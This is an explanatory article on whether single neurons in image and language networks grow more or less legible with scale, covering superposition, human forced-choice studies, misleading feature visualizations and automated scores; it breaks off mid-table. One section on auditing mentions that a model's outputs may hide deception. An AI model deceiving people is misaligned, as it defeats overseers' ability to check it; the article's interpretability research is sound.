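# How readable single neurons are in larger and smaller vision and language networks

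## What it means to read a neuron, and what counts as scale

An artificial neural network is made of many simple units called neurons, each of which turns many numbers into one. Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out what a network computes by studying its parts, and the neuron is the most obvious part to start with. A neuron is legible if a person can look at its behaviour and say what it responds to, such as dog heads. A network full of legible neurons would be much less of a black box. Networks have grown enormously since researchers first tried to read neurons. Since 2023, several groups have measured whether neurons in image and language models became easier or harder to read as the models grew. The results have mostly disappointed people who hoped that growth would help.

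### What a neuron computes

A neuron takes the outputs of neurons in the previous layer, multiplies each by a weight set during training, adds the results and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. For inputs x₁ to xₙ, weights w₁ to wₙ and bias b, the neuron's activation is then ReLU(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b).

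In a convolutional network, long the standard design for images, a neuron's weights cover a small patch, and the network slides the same weights across the whole image. This produces a map, called a channel, with one activation per position. Researchers usually treat a channel as a single unit and average its activations over the image. A transformer, the design behind today's language models and many vision models, cuts its input into tokens (pieces of words or patches of an image). It alternates between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which process each token separately. An MLP neuron is one of the numbers in the middle of an MLP layer, just after the nonlinearity, and has one activation for every token.

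In *Toy Models of Superposition*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) use the word "neuron" only for coordinates that the architecture singles out, for example by applying a nonlinearity such as ReLU to each one separately. This excludes the coordinates of a transformer's residual stream, the running vector it carries between layers for each token. One could rotate that vector, undo the rotation in the weights that read it, and get a network that behaves exactly as before, so there is no reason to expect its individual coordinates to mean anything. A nonlinearity that acts on each coordinate separately breaks this symmetry. That makes the network more likely to align its representations with individual neurons, but does not guarantee it.

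Researchers mostly guess a neuron's role from the inputs that activate it. They run a large dataset through the network and collect exemplars, the real inputs that activate the neuron most strongly. For image models, they can also adjust a picture's pixels step by step to raise the activation, which produces a synthetic image called a feature visualization. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) explain that feature visualizations give causal evidence, since everything in them is there because it made the neuron fire more, while exemplars show how the neuron responds to ordinary images and can reveal a second kind of trigger. One of their most thorough cases is a family of curve detectors in an early layer of InceptionV1, a Google image classifier also known as GoogLeNet. These neurons respond to curved edges with a radius of about 60 pixels. Artificial curves activate them only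 near the expected angle, and straight lines do not activate them strongly. As an image that activates one detector slowly rotates, that detector stops firing and the next in the family starts.

Few neurons are studied in such detail, so comparing networks requires a measure of legibility that takes less work. Legibility here means how well a person, or a machine used in place of a person, can describe or predict what a unit responds to. Researchers have tested, for instance, whether people who have seen a unit's example images can pick which of two new images activates it more, and how closely activations predicted from a written explanation match the real ones.

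### Neurons with several meanings

A neuron may respond to a feature, which is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve, a floppy ear, or the fact that a text is in Korean. A network can also represent a feature without giving it a neuron. The term is hard to define more precisely. Elhage and colleagues loosely define features as properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They also consider counting any function of the input, but that would include arbitrary mixtures like "cat plus car". Counting only properties that humans understand would exclude any that a network has discovered but people have not. They concede that their definition is slightly circular. It also leans towards one answer about scale, because it assumes that every feature gets its own neuron in a large enough network.

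A neuron that responds to one feature is monosemantic, and a neuron that responds to several unrelated features is polysemantic. The classic polysemantic example is unit 4e:55 in InceptionV1, which responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues used feature visualization to show that the unit responds to whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, with no element common to cats and cars. Polysemantic neurons also make the connections between neurons hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 possible relations, which are too many to consider one at a time.

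The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by representing them as overlapping directions in activation space. This space has one axis per neuron, so a layer's state on a given input is a point in it, and a feature is a direction in which the point moves when that feature is present. A space of n dimensions can hold at most n directions at right angles to one another, but the number it can hold that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with n. A network can use these extra directions if it can tolerate some interference between features.

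### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues showed this by training a tiny network to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. The input x has five values, each of which is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network computes h = Wx, where h has two entries, and then rebuilds the input as x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b). Each column of W is a two-dimensional vector that represents one feature. Training minimises the squared error, with errors on more important features weighted more heavily.

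When all five features are always active, the network represents the two most important ones on separate axes and drops the other three. At 80% sparsity, it represents four features as two pairs of arrows, with the arrows in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represents all five as arrows that form a pentagon, and each feature effectively gets two fifths of a dimension.

The drawback is that features interfere with each other. Neighbouring arrows in a regular pentagon are 72° apart and overlap by cos 72°, about 0.31. Arrows two steps apart overlap by cos 144°, about −0.81. With arrows of length 1 and active features at full strength, the network's readings before the bias and the ReLU are as follows.

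| Features really present | Reading for 1 | Reading for 2 | Reading for 3 | Reading for 4 | Reading for 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 alone | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31 | 1.31 | −0.50 | −1.62 | −0.50 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

When only feature 1 is active, the errors are easy to correct. The ReLU removes the negative readings, a negative bias removes the false 0.31s, and slightly longer arrows offset the bias's reduction of the true reading. When features 1 and 3 are active together, the strongest signal is for feature 2, which is absent. Superposition is useful only because such coincidences are rare. If each of five features is active a tenth of the time, two or more coincide on about 8% of inputs. At 80% sparsity, where the figure is 26%, the network used only opposite pairs. A feature that appears alone then pushes its partner's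 reading below zero, and the ReLU alone removes the error.

The two entries of h are not strictly neurons, since no nonlinearity acts on them, so Elhage and colleagues also trained a network with 40 ReLU neurons in its hidden layer to compute the absolute values of 100 features. When features were frequently active, each neuron represented just one. As the features became rarer, a few neurons became polysemantic, and eventually all of them did. In between, many neurons had one strong meaning and one or more weak ones. The highest activations of such a neuron suggest a single meaning even though its middling ones are mixed, which is a problem for anyone who reads neurons from their top exemplars. Elhage and colleagues say it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks" from these results.

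A neuron can also become polysemantic without superposition. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with a single on-off neuron and four equally common features, exactly one of which is present at a time and each of which predicts a different next word. If the neuron fires only for feature A, the network predicts perfectly on a quarter of the inputs and guesses among three words on the rest, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for both A and B, the network always guesses between two words, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training will favour the mixed neuron because its loss is lower. The same group also trained networks in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which makes superposition impossible, and still did not get cleanly readable neurons.

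A sparse autoencoder is a second network used to undo the mixing in a model that has already been trained. It rewrites a layer's activations as a few active entries from a large dictionary of directions. Its encoder multiplies the activation vector by a matrix, adds a bias and applies a ReLU, which gives one non-negative number per dictionary entry. Its decoder multiplies each entry's direction by its number and adds the results to rebuild the original vector. Training penalises both the squared error of the reconstruction and the sum of the entries' activations, and the second penalty pushes most entries to zero on any given input. Bricken and colleagues applied this method to the 512 MLP neurons of a one-layer language model, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries, and studied one with 4,096 in detail. One of the model's neurons responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP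 requests and Korean text. According to Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components*, the dictionary has separate entries for HTTP requests, DNA sequences and legal language. Researchers often call the entries "features", although each is an estimate of one.

### Model size, data and training

"Scale" can mean the size of the model, the amount of training data or the amount of training. Model size is normally the number of parameters, the weights and biases that training adjusts. The amount of training is how long this adjustment continues, and it can be increased without new data by repeating the same examples. Even model size is only a rough proxy for the number of neurons, which is what the superposition argument is about. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) examines language models whose parameter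 counts range from about 100 million to 30 billion, a factor of 300, while their neuron counts range from about 40 thousand to 2 million, a factor of 50.

Scale is also distinct from architecture, training objective, and how well a network performs its task. These tend to vary together because researchers compare networks already trained for other purposes. For *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) chose nine networks that differ in several of these ways. The smallest, GoogLeNet, has 6.8 million parameters and the largest, ConvNeXt-B, has 89 million, but the two also differ in nearly every detail of their design. To vary the amount of data, they compared networks trained on 1 million labelled ImageNet photographs with networks of the same basic type pretrained on 400 million web images from LAION. The latter are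 CLIP models, which learn to match pictures with captions instead of sorting them into categories, so the objective changed along with the data. Accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60% to 85%, and they plotted legibility against it separately.

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) compared vision transformers of matched size and found that those pretrained on broad data for many later uses had less legible features than one trained on labelled categories. Performance on later tasks did not predict legibility. They tested sparse autoencoder features, so the result provides little direct evidence about neurons, but it shows that a difference in legibility between an old small network and a new large one need not come from size.

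### Why growth might help, and why it might hurt

The pentagon example suggests that polysemantic neurons arise because a network has fewer neurons than features to represent, so larger networks should be able to give more features a neuron of their own. Zimmermann and colleagues started from this hypothesis and added a second argument for it. Networks trained on larger datasets make decisions and mistakes more like those of humans, perhaps because they rely on features that humans also use.

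An earlier version comes from Chris Olah, then head of an interpretability team at OpenAI, whose views Hubinger (2019) wrote up in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*. Olah argued that very simple models are easy to read, while somewhat larger ones are confusing because they lack the capacity to represent the concepts they need and use muddled ones instead. As models become more powerful still, their concepts get crisper. Olah's evidence was that InceptionV1 is easier to interpret than the older AlexNet. Olah expected models to become harder to read again around human-level performance, as their concepts stayed crisp but became increasingly alien. A neuron representing one of these alien concepts would be monosemantic but still unreadable to humans.

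The opposite expectation is that a larger network will use its extra room for more features. Language has a very long tail of rare features. Language models store information about people who, Elhage and colleagues guess, come up less than once in a million tokens, and such rare features are the easiest to store in superposition. The added features may also be more abstract, and abstract features tend to be rare. In InceptionV1 the share of polysemantic neurons rises with depth, as the toy networks would suggest if higher-level features occur less often. Elhage and colleagues left open whether, with enough scale, superposition would vanish, involve a constant fraction of the features, or increase.

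Scale may well affect image and language models differently. *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?* reproduces an exchange in which the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda objected to Olah's curve on the grounds that one-layer language models are easier to interpret than large ones, "completely unlike images". The reply was that language models might not have got past the confusing stretch of the curve yet. That is possible, but it makes the curve hard to refute, because almost any decline in legibility can count as the stretch before the improvement.

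The two expectations conflict less than they appear to, because a network could gain readable neurons in number while they become a smaller share of the total. Dravid and colleagues predict this pattern from a model of which features get their own neuron. A study that samples neurons at random and averages their readability would show only the falling share.

### Looking inside to check a system

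Much of the interest in reading neurons comes from people who hope to check AI systems by looking inside them. In Hubinger's account, Olah mainly hoped to audit networks before deployment, by examining what a network had learned and discarding it if it had learned something dangerous. OpenAI, introducing its 2023 study of neurons in language models, noted that a model's outputs might not reveal whether it uses biased heuristics or engages in deception. The most ambitious audit would list every feature in a network to show that it has no mechanism for deceiving people. If the neurons were monosemantic, this would amount to going through them one by one. If neurons become harder to read as networks grow, this method will work less well on larger systems, which most need an audit.

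Even so, reading single neurons falls far short of understanding the model. A description of what activates a neuron leaves out what the neuron does next. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. The neuron might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might add one to a count of sentences. A description can also fit every text that the researchers tried and fail on unusual ones, because it describes a correlation rather than a mechanism. Nor do unreadable neurons prove that a model is unreadable. Tests of single units assume that features line up with units, as Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge about their own tests. A low score might therefore mean that the network has no clear features, or only that its clear features lie along directions that no single neuron follows.

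## Human tests of neurons in nine vision models

Much of the human evidence on scale comes from one task, in which people predict which of two images activates a unit more. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) designed the task in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* to test whether feature visualizations help people understand convolutional neural networks (CNNs). In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues used it to compare nine networks and found no sign that the larger ones had more readable units.

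### One trial of the forced-choice task

Each trial tests one unit. On one side of the screen, the participant sees nine reference images that activate the unit very strongly. On the other side are nine that activate it very weakly or push its value far below zero, which can happen because the researchers read the value before the ReLU. Two new photographs, the queries, appear in the middle. One comes from the top of the unit's activation range and the other from the bottom, and the participant must pick the one from the top. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

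Suppose the nine strong references show dogs' heads, the nine weak ones show plates of food, and the queries are a terrier on a sofa and a bowl of soup. The participant can easily choose the terrier without naming the feature or knowing what a neural network is. Borowski and colleagues told lay participants that the strong references were a computer program's "favorite images" and asked which query would be another favourite. Participants clicked a number from 1 to 3 to show how confident they were, took as long as they liked, and learned the right answer after each trial.

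The network was InceptionV1, or GoogLeNet, the classifier with the curve detectors and the cat-and-car unit. In a first experiment, ten people who knew about convolutional networks judged 45 units. They chose correctly 92% of the time when the references were exemplars (real photographs) and 82% of the time when they were feature visualizations. With exemplars, which were meant as a simple baseline for the visualizations to beat, participants were also more confident and about 3.7 seconds faster on correct answers. Without references they were close to chance, so the queries alone did not reveal the answer.

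A second experiment, with 23 people and 80 units, varied the number of reference images. With one strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones, accuracy was 73% for exemplars and 64% for visualizations. With nine strongly and nine weakly activating images, it rose to 91% and 72%. Experts did no better than lay people, which later let researchers move the task online and recruit far more participants.

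A high score shows that people can predict a unit's response at its extremes, which is less than understanding the unit. The references and queries both come from the extremes of the unit's range, so the task doesn't test how the unit behaves on ordinary images. A polysemantic unit, which has more than one meaning, can also be quite predictable. If half the exemplars for a unit show cats and the other half show cars, a participant can correctly match a new photograph of a car to the cars. People can also succeed for no obvious reason. After looking through individual units, Borowski and colleagues wrote that they were "often surprised that participants identified the correct image".

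### How the 2023 study compared nine networks

The table lists the nine networks that Zimmermann and colleagues chose, from smallest to largest. Its last column gives the rank correlation between a layer's depth in the network and how readable its units are. A positive number means that units in later layers tended to be easier to read.

| Network | What distinguishes it | Correlation of legibility with depth |
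|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | The oldest design, with 6.8 million parameters | 0.28 |
| DenseNet-201 | Many more layers | 0.17 |
| ResNet-50 | The standard against which several others vary | 0.16 |
| Robust ResNet-50 | A ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial images | 0.09 |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | A ResNet-50 trained on 400 million captioned web images | 0.39 |
| WideResNet-50 | A ResNet-50 with wider layers | −0.16 |
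| ViT-B | A vision transformer | 0.26 |
| CLIP ViT-B | A vision transformer trained on the captioned web images | 0.64 |
| ConvNeXt-B | A recent convolutional design, with 89 million parameters | −0.09 |

Adversarial images are pictures with small changes, often invisible to people, that make a network give a wrong answer.

The researchers chose each network's 84 units by picking a layer at random, with every eligible layer equally likely, and then a unit at random within it. Later layers of a convolutional network usually have more units, so drawing from all units at once would have produced mostly late ones. A network's score is therefore closer to an average over its layers than over its neurons. The researchers left out the very first convolutional layers, whose weights people can inspect directly. In the transformers, they used only the MLP layers.

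The figure of 84 units per network came from a pilot in which members of the lab compared GoogLeNet with Robust ResNet-50. The two networks differed by 10 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 15 points. Zimmermann and colleagues treated a 10-point difference between networks as practically relevant and calculated that they needed about 86 units per network to detect it. They chose 84 because the trials then divided evenly among participants. Each unit had ten different sets of images, and three people answered each set, for 30 responses per unit. Testing a network with one kind of reference image therefore took 2,520 responses, or 63 people doing 40 trials each.

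The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The researchers discarded responses from anyone who rushed through the instructions, needed more than three attempts at the practice trials, or failed more than one of five trials with obvious answers. They also discarded responses from workers who finished implausibly fast or slowly, or who chose the same screen position more than 90% of the time. They kept 76,000 of 133,310 responses, and rejected about 10,600 of the others only because the worker had already taken part. None of the checks depended on whether the answers to the real trials were correct, so they did not select directly for high scores.

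### About 80% correct in every network

With exemplars as references, people answered correctly about 80% of the time for all nine networks. They did no better on any network than on GoogLeNet, and they did worse on ConvNeXt and ViT, the newest designs. Most differences between pairs of networks were not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

A network's accuracy at classifying ImageNet photographs had no relation to how legible its neurons were with exemplars. How closely its decisions resemble those of people had no relation either, which counts against the argument that training on more data makes neurons more legible by making networks more human-like.

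The study was good at detecting large differences but much worse at detecting small ones. If units varied as much as in the pilot, each network's average has a standard error of about 1.6 points, and the difference between two averages is uncertain by about 4.5 points either way. The study could easily have missed a gain or loss of 2 or 3 points. On their project page, Zimmermann and colleagues write that GoogLeNet is "still more interpretable than eight state-of-the-art vision models". Their statistics support the weaker claim that none of the eight is clearly easier to read.

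Readability varied far more among units within a network than between networks, and it is hard to say why. The researchers suspected that a unit would be easier to read if its activation was concentrated in one part of the image, since people could then see what had triggered it. They also expected units that rarely fire to be easier to read, since they might respond to something very specific. Neither property predicted readability well.

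In the two CLIP networks, later layers were clearly easier to read than early ones. The correlation between depth and readability was much weaker in the ResNet-50 and ViT-B trained on ImageNet. Zimmermann and colleagues concluded that training on large datasets might make later layers more readable and early ones less so, in which case an average over layers would hide the change. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. A rank correlation reflects the order of the layers but not the size of the differences between them. The CLIP models also had a different training objective, so the amount of data may not be the cause.

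### Why feature visualizations make poor evidence

The researchers repeated the experiment with feature visualizations for the seven convolutional networks. They skipped the transformers because the only available visualization method added large amounts of noise, and the images were unintelligible without it. People did worse with visualizations than with exemplars for every network, which extends the 2020 finding beyond GoogLeNet. With visualizations, too, scores were lower for more accurate networks.

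This could mean that better networks have less legible units, or that the method for making the images works less well on them. Earlier researchers had tuned the method's settings for GoogLeNet, and Zimmermann and colleagues found that those settings transferred poorly to other networks. They tried to make the comparison fair by choosing settings separately for each unit, optimizing until progress levelled off, and making the set of images as varied as possible while each still activated the unit at least as strongly as any real photograph. This equalises how strongly the images activate a unit, but it cannot guarantee that they are equally easy for people to understand.

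Robust ResNet-50's scores give a reason to doubt the visualization method. With visualizations, it scored far higher than the ordinary ResNet-50 and significantly higher than every other network except GoogLeNet, but with exemplars it scored about the same as the other networks. An optimizer that adjusts pixels to raise an activation tends to find noise-like patterns that exploit the network's vulnerability to adversarial images. A robust network has fewer of these patterns, so the optimizer has to produce something people can recognise. The visualization score therefore depends partly on how vulnerable a network is to adversarial patterns, which is separate from what its units respond to in photographs.

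Other experiments also cast doubt on visualizations. Their supposed advantage over photographs is that they isolate what causes a unit to fire. A photograph of a dog contains eyes, fur and a whole face, and it is hard to tell which of them matters. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested whether visualizations help people identify the cause. They made two copies of a strongly activating photograph and covered part of each with a plain square, placed where it lowered the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to say which copy still activated the unit more. If visualizations reveal causes, people who have seen them should know which part of the picture matters.

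People were right 67% of the time with visualizations, between 66% and 67% with exemplars or other kinds of reference, and 60% with no references. The visualizations helped a little, but no more than ordinary photographs did. People beat chance even without any information about the unit, perhaps because they assumed that covering the main object would matter more than covering a patch of sky.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, went further and built networks whose visualizations are completely misleading. They started with a unit F that responds to feathers and a unit D that responds to donuts. They then added a small classifier E that outputs 1 when the input is a photograph and 0 when it is a synthetic image. With k a very large number, a new unit A computes, in effect,

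A = ReLU(D − kE) + ReLU(F − k(1 − E)).

For a photograph, E is 1, so the first term is zero and A behaves like the feather unit. For a synthetic image, E is 0, so the second term is zero and A behaves like the donut unit. Visualizing A therefore shows donuts, although on photographs it responds only to feathers. The researchers did this to every unit in the last layer of InceptionV1, and the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. The method works because synthetic images are easy to tell from photographs, and their classifier did so correctly 99.5% of the time.

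Geirhos and colleagues also ran a test on ordinary networks, which is more relevant here because nobody tampered with the nine networks in the 2023 comparison. A good visualization of a cat unit should contain things that cats have, such as paws, and should therefore activate many of the same units along the way as photographs of cats do. They checked this layer by layer and found that the visualizations took largely different paths through the network. An image can apparently activate a unit strongly through a path that photographs seldom use. They also proved that nobody can guarantee that a visualization is reliable without already knowing a lot about the network's structure.

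For these reasons, the flat result with exemplars deserves more weight than the decline with visualizations. Exemplars are at least the kind of image the network was built to process.

### Harder versions of the task

The 80% score came from the standard task, which is about as easy as it can be. For each unit, the researchers drew the strong references from the 180 images in ImageNet's training set that activated it most, and the strong query from the next 20. The strong images therefore all came from the top 200 of about 1.28 million, or roughly one image in 6,400.

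To see whether people understood the units more generally, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on ResNet-50 and CLIP ResNet-50 with the same references but less extreme queries. The strong query came from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations in the medium version, the 95th in the hard version and the 85th in the very hard version. The weak query also became less extreme.

Performance fell steeply at the 99th percentile and fell further at lower percentiles. With feature visualizations, tested only on ResNet-50, it dropped almost to chance. The units that people found easiest in the standard task were not reliably easier than the rest at these lower percentiles, so a high score on that task is a poor guide to whether people understand a unit's weaker responses.

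The researchers describe the step to the 99th percentile as a small change. It is small in percentiles, but about 12,800 training images activate a unit more strongly than one at the 99th percentile does. A participant who has seen nine images from the top 180 must now recognise one ranked much lower. Yet an image that activates the unit more strongly than 99% of the others do is still a strong example by ordinary standards, and someone who really knew what the unit responded to should be able to recognise it.

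The harder versions of the task may be unfair. If a unit responds most strongly to dogs and less strongly to wheels, references showing dogs do not help with a query showing a wheel. To check for this, Zimmermann and colleagues plotted the activations of 15 GoogLeNet units. They found a single smooth peak for each, with no separate bump at the top, and argued that the easy and hard queries should therefore reflect the same behaviour. But several features with overlapping ranges of activation can also add up to one smooth peak, which weakens the argument. Units with one strong meaning and some weaker ones, like those in the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, would produce this pattern of good performance at the highest activations and confusion at lower ones.

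If that is the explanation, the objection shows that the units are hard to read and gives no reason to discard the result. Someone who knows only the images that activate a unit most strongly will be wrong about most of the times it is active. However, the experiment provides little evidence about model size, because it covered two networks of the same basic type and nobody tested whether the drop is less steep in larger ones.

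### People beat chance without useful examples

The comparison between networks also assumes that guessing produces the same score in each one. This may not hold, because some participants in the 2020 experiments said they sometimes worked by exclusion. If one query obviously belonged with the weakly activating references, they chose the other and did not need to know what the unit responded to.

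A separate research group, Colin and colleagues, measured how well people can score with this strategy. They used trials from the 2023 study for ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32, the vision transformer in that comparison. They kept the weak references but replaced the strong ones with images from the middle of the unit's range, ranked 25,000th out of 50,000. Such images reveal almost nothing about what activates the unit. If the task measured only understanding of the unit's preferred feature, people should have scored 50%.

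For ResNet-50, 62 participants scored 60.0% over 2,480 trials (95% confidence interval 58.1% to 62.0%). For ViT-B/32, 46 participants scored 53.6% over 1,840 trials (51.3% to 55.9%). Both scores are significantly above chance and the intervals do not overlap, so exclusion works in both networks but works better in ResNet-50.

In the 2023 study, people scored 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. When Colin and colleagues subtracted each model's control score, the order reversed, with ViT-B/32 about 26 points above its baseline and ResNet-50 only 23.

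Another reasonable correction, besides subtraction, accounts for how much each network's score can rise above its baseline. A network with a baseline of 60% can gain at most 40 points, while one with a baseline of 53.6% can gain 46.4. Suppose people understand the unit in a fraction u of trials and always get those right, and do only as well as in the control in the rest. If b is the control score, the total score is s = u + (1 − u)b, so u = (s − b)/(1 − b). The table shows the resulting values of u.

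| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Score in the 2023 study | 83% | 80% |
| Score with uninformative references | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| Points above that baseline | 23.0 | 26.4 |
| u, assuming a baseline of 50% | 66% | 60% |
| u, using the measured baseline | 57.5% | 56.9% |

By this calculation, the two networks are practically tied. The reversal depends on which subtraction is used, but ResNet-50's lead disappears under either correction. What the control measures is also debatable, because knowing what a unit does not respond to is still knowledge about the unit. Some of the 60% may therefore reflect modest understanding rather than a flaw in the task.

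Nobody ran this control on the other seven networks. If their baselines differ as much as these two do, a difference of a few points between raw scores means very little. Suppose two networks both score 80%, but one has a baseline of 60.0% and the other has a baseline of 53.6%. By the formula above, people would understand the units in 50% of trials for the first and 57% for the second. Unequal baselines could therefore hide a moderate benefit of scale, and they could equally well have produced the low scores of ViT and ConvNeXt.

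Exclusion may also explain part of the drop in the harder versions of the task, because the weak query there is less extreme too and so harder to rule out.

### How far the result applies to scale

The nine networks cover a limited range of sizes. ConvNeXt-B has 13 times as many parameters as GoogLeNet, but by the time of the study researchers had trained a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters, about 250 times as many as ConvNeXt-B. Zimmermann and colleagues could not test it because its developers had not released the weights. Given the trends they had seen, they thought testing more models was unlikely to change their findings much. This guess extends a mostly flat trend to a much larger range of sizes than they measured.

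Few of the comparisons isolate size, even within this range, because the networks also differ in design and in how the researchers sampled their units. They took GoogLeNet's units only from the last layers of each building block, in line with earlier work, but included layers inside the blocks in other convolutional networks. This gave GoogLeNet an advantage if a block's output is easier to read than its inner layers. The CLIP networks were at a disadvantage because their exemplars came from ImageNet, although they learned from web images, and some of their units may respond mainly to things that ImageNet hardly contains.

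Comparing ResNet-50 with WideResNet-50 is the closest thing to a clean test of size, since WideResNet-50 has the same general design with more channels per layer. More channels mean more neurons, so by the superposition argument WideResNet-50 should have clearer units, but people scored about 80% for both. This is evidence against the hopeful view, though it comes from only one pair of networks, and units with several meanings can still score fairly well on this task.

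Zimmermann and colleagues defended the assumption that features line up with individual units by noting that participants did better than chance, so looking at single units cannot be entirely misguided. They added that this does not rule out other ways of encoding features. Their argument still holds after the 2026 control, since 80% is well above 60%, but it shows only that single units carry some readable information.

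They granted that the networks could, in theory, already be interpretable and that researchers may not yet have found the right way to explain them. But they replied that they had used the two best and most widely used methods available and found no improvement with scale using either. This is a fair reply to anyone who claims that larger networks are easier to read with existing tools. It is less persuasive as a claim about the networks themselves, because a unit that looks clear with one method can easily look obscure with the other. In their own data, the correlation between a unit's score with exemplars and its score with visualizations ranged from 0.11 to 0.46 across the seven networks.

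A larger comparison would have helped with several of these problems, but human participants are expensive. The 2023 study cost about $12,000, mostly in payments to workers. The researchers estimated that testing all of the roughly 7,000 units in GoogLeNet, just one small network, would take more than 200,000 responses and about $25,000. They therefore released their data as ImageNet Mechanistic Interpretability, hoping that others would use it to develop automatic measures that agree with human judgments. The dataset contains the responses, confidence ratings and reaction times for 767 units, along with the images participants saw. An automated version of the task has since extended the comparison to 835 models.

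## A machine score for 835 vision models

Studies become expensive when people have to judge more than a few hundred units, so researchers have also tried to measure legibility by computer. Two of their methods are relevant to network size, but they count different things and rank GoogLeNet differently. A 2017 method placed it near the bottom of a short list, below larger networks, while a 2024 method placed it first among 835 models.

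### Counting units that match a concept

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) checked units against a fixed list of concepts. Their dataset, Broden, has labels for 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, materials, object parts, objects and scenes. Most of the labels mark the exact pixels where a concept appears. For each unit, they found the threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of image positions. They then compared the regions above the threshold with the labelled pixels for each concept, using a measure called intersection over union (IoU):

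IoU = (pixels in both the unit's regions and the concept) ÷ (pixels in either one).

A unit counted as a detector for its best-matching concept if the IoU was above 0.04, which is a lenient threshold. For example, if a unit's regions cover 0.5% of all pixels and dogs cover 1%, the unit passes as a dog detector when about 12% of its regions' area falls on dogs. That is well above the 1% expected by chance, but the other 88% could fall on anything, so polysemantic units can pass. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not how the networks ranked.

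They also asked people whether the labels for AlexNet units fitted the image patches that activated each unit most, testing only units that people had already found interpretable. In the last convolutional layer, people accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of descriptions written by humans. In the first layer, they accepted 37% of the automatic labels. The method also doesn't count a unit as interpretable if it responds to something clear that is missing from Broden.

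Bau and colleagues scored each network by counting the distinct concepts for which its last convolutional layer had at least one detector. ResNet-152 scored highest, followed by VGG-16, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) added DenseNet-161, which came second. Both papers suggest that deeper networks are more interpretable. The ranking fits that only loosely, because VGG-16, with 16 layers, scored higher than GoogLeNet, with 22.

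A count of concepts also favours layers with many units. The last convolutional layer has 2,048 units in ResNet-152, 512 in VGG-16 and 256 in AlexNet. When Zhou and colleagues divided the number of concepts by the number of units, VGG-16 came first. They preferred the raw count because it better reflects the range of concepts a network represents. That choice is sensible for their purpose, but a higher count does not show that a typical unit is easier to read in a larger network.

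An experiment on AlexNet shows how the two measures can diverge. When Bau and colleagues widened its last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 units, the layer detected many more concepts, with almost no change in accuracy. Widening it further, to 1,024 and then 2,048 units, did not significantly increase the number of concepts. The number of distinct concepts per unit must therefore have fallen by more than half between 768 and 2,048 units. The share of readable units could have fallen less, because some of the extra units may have been readable but detected the same concepts as other units.

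They also found that randomly rotating the activations of AlexNet's last convolutional layer reduced the number of detected concepts by 80%, although a network can compute exactly the same thing from rotated activations. Single units are therefore much more readable than arbitrary directions, which gives researchers a reason to test them. Adding batch normalization, which rescales activations during training, also greatly reduced the number of concepts, even though the network's size did not change and its accuracy rose slightly, from 50.0% to 50.5%.

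### How the Machine Interpretability Score works

*Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) automated the forced-choice task without a list of concepts. Its Machine Interpretability Score (MIS) estimates the probability that a person would pick the right query for a given unit.

The estimate relies on DreamSim, a model of how similar two images look to people. DreamSim turns each image into a vector using several pretrained vision networks, which its developers adjusted to match human judgments. The similarity of two images is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way.

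Call a trial's strong and weak references E⁺ and E⁻, and its strongly and weakly activating queries q⁺ and q⁻. Let s(q, E) be the average similarity between a query and the nine images in a set. The computer first works out how much more each query resembles the strong references than the weak ones:

Δ⁺ = s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻)

Δ⁻ = s(q⁻, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁻)

The right choice is clear when Δ⁺ is much larger than Δ⁻. A sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), turns the gap into a probability between 0 and 1:

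p = σ((Δ⁺ − Δ⁻)/α), with α = 0.16.

The unit's MIS is the average of p over 20 trials with different images.

In the earlier example, a unit has dogs as its strong references, food as its weak ones, and a terrier and a bowl of soup as queries. The similarities below are invented.

| Query | Average similarity to the dogs | Average similarity to the food | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
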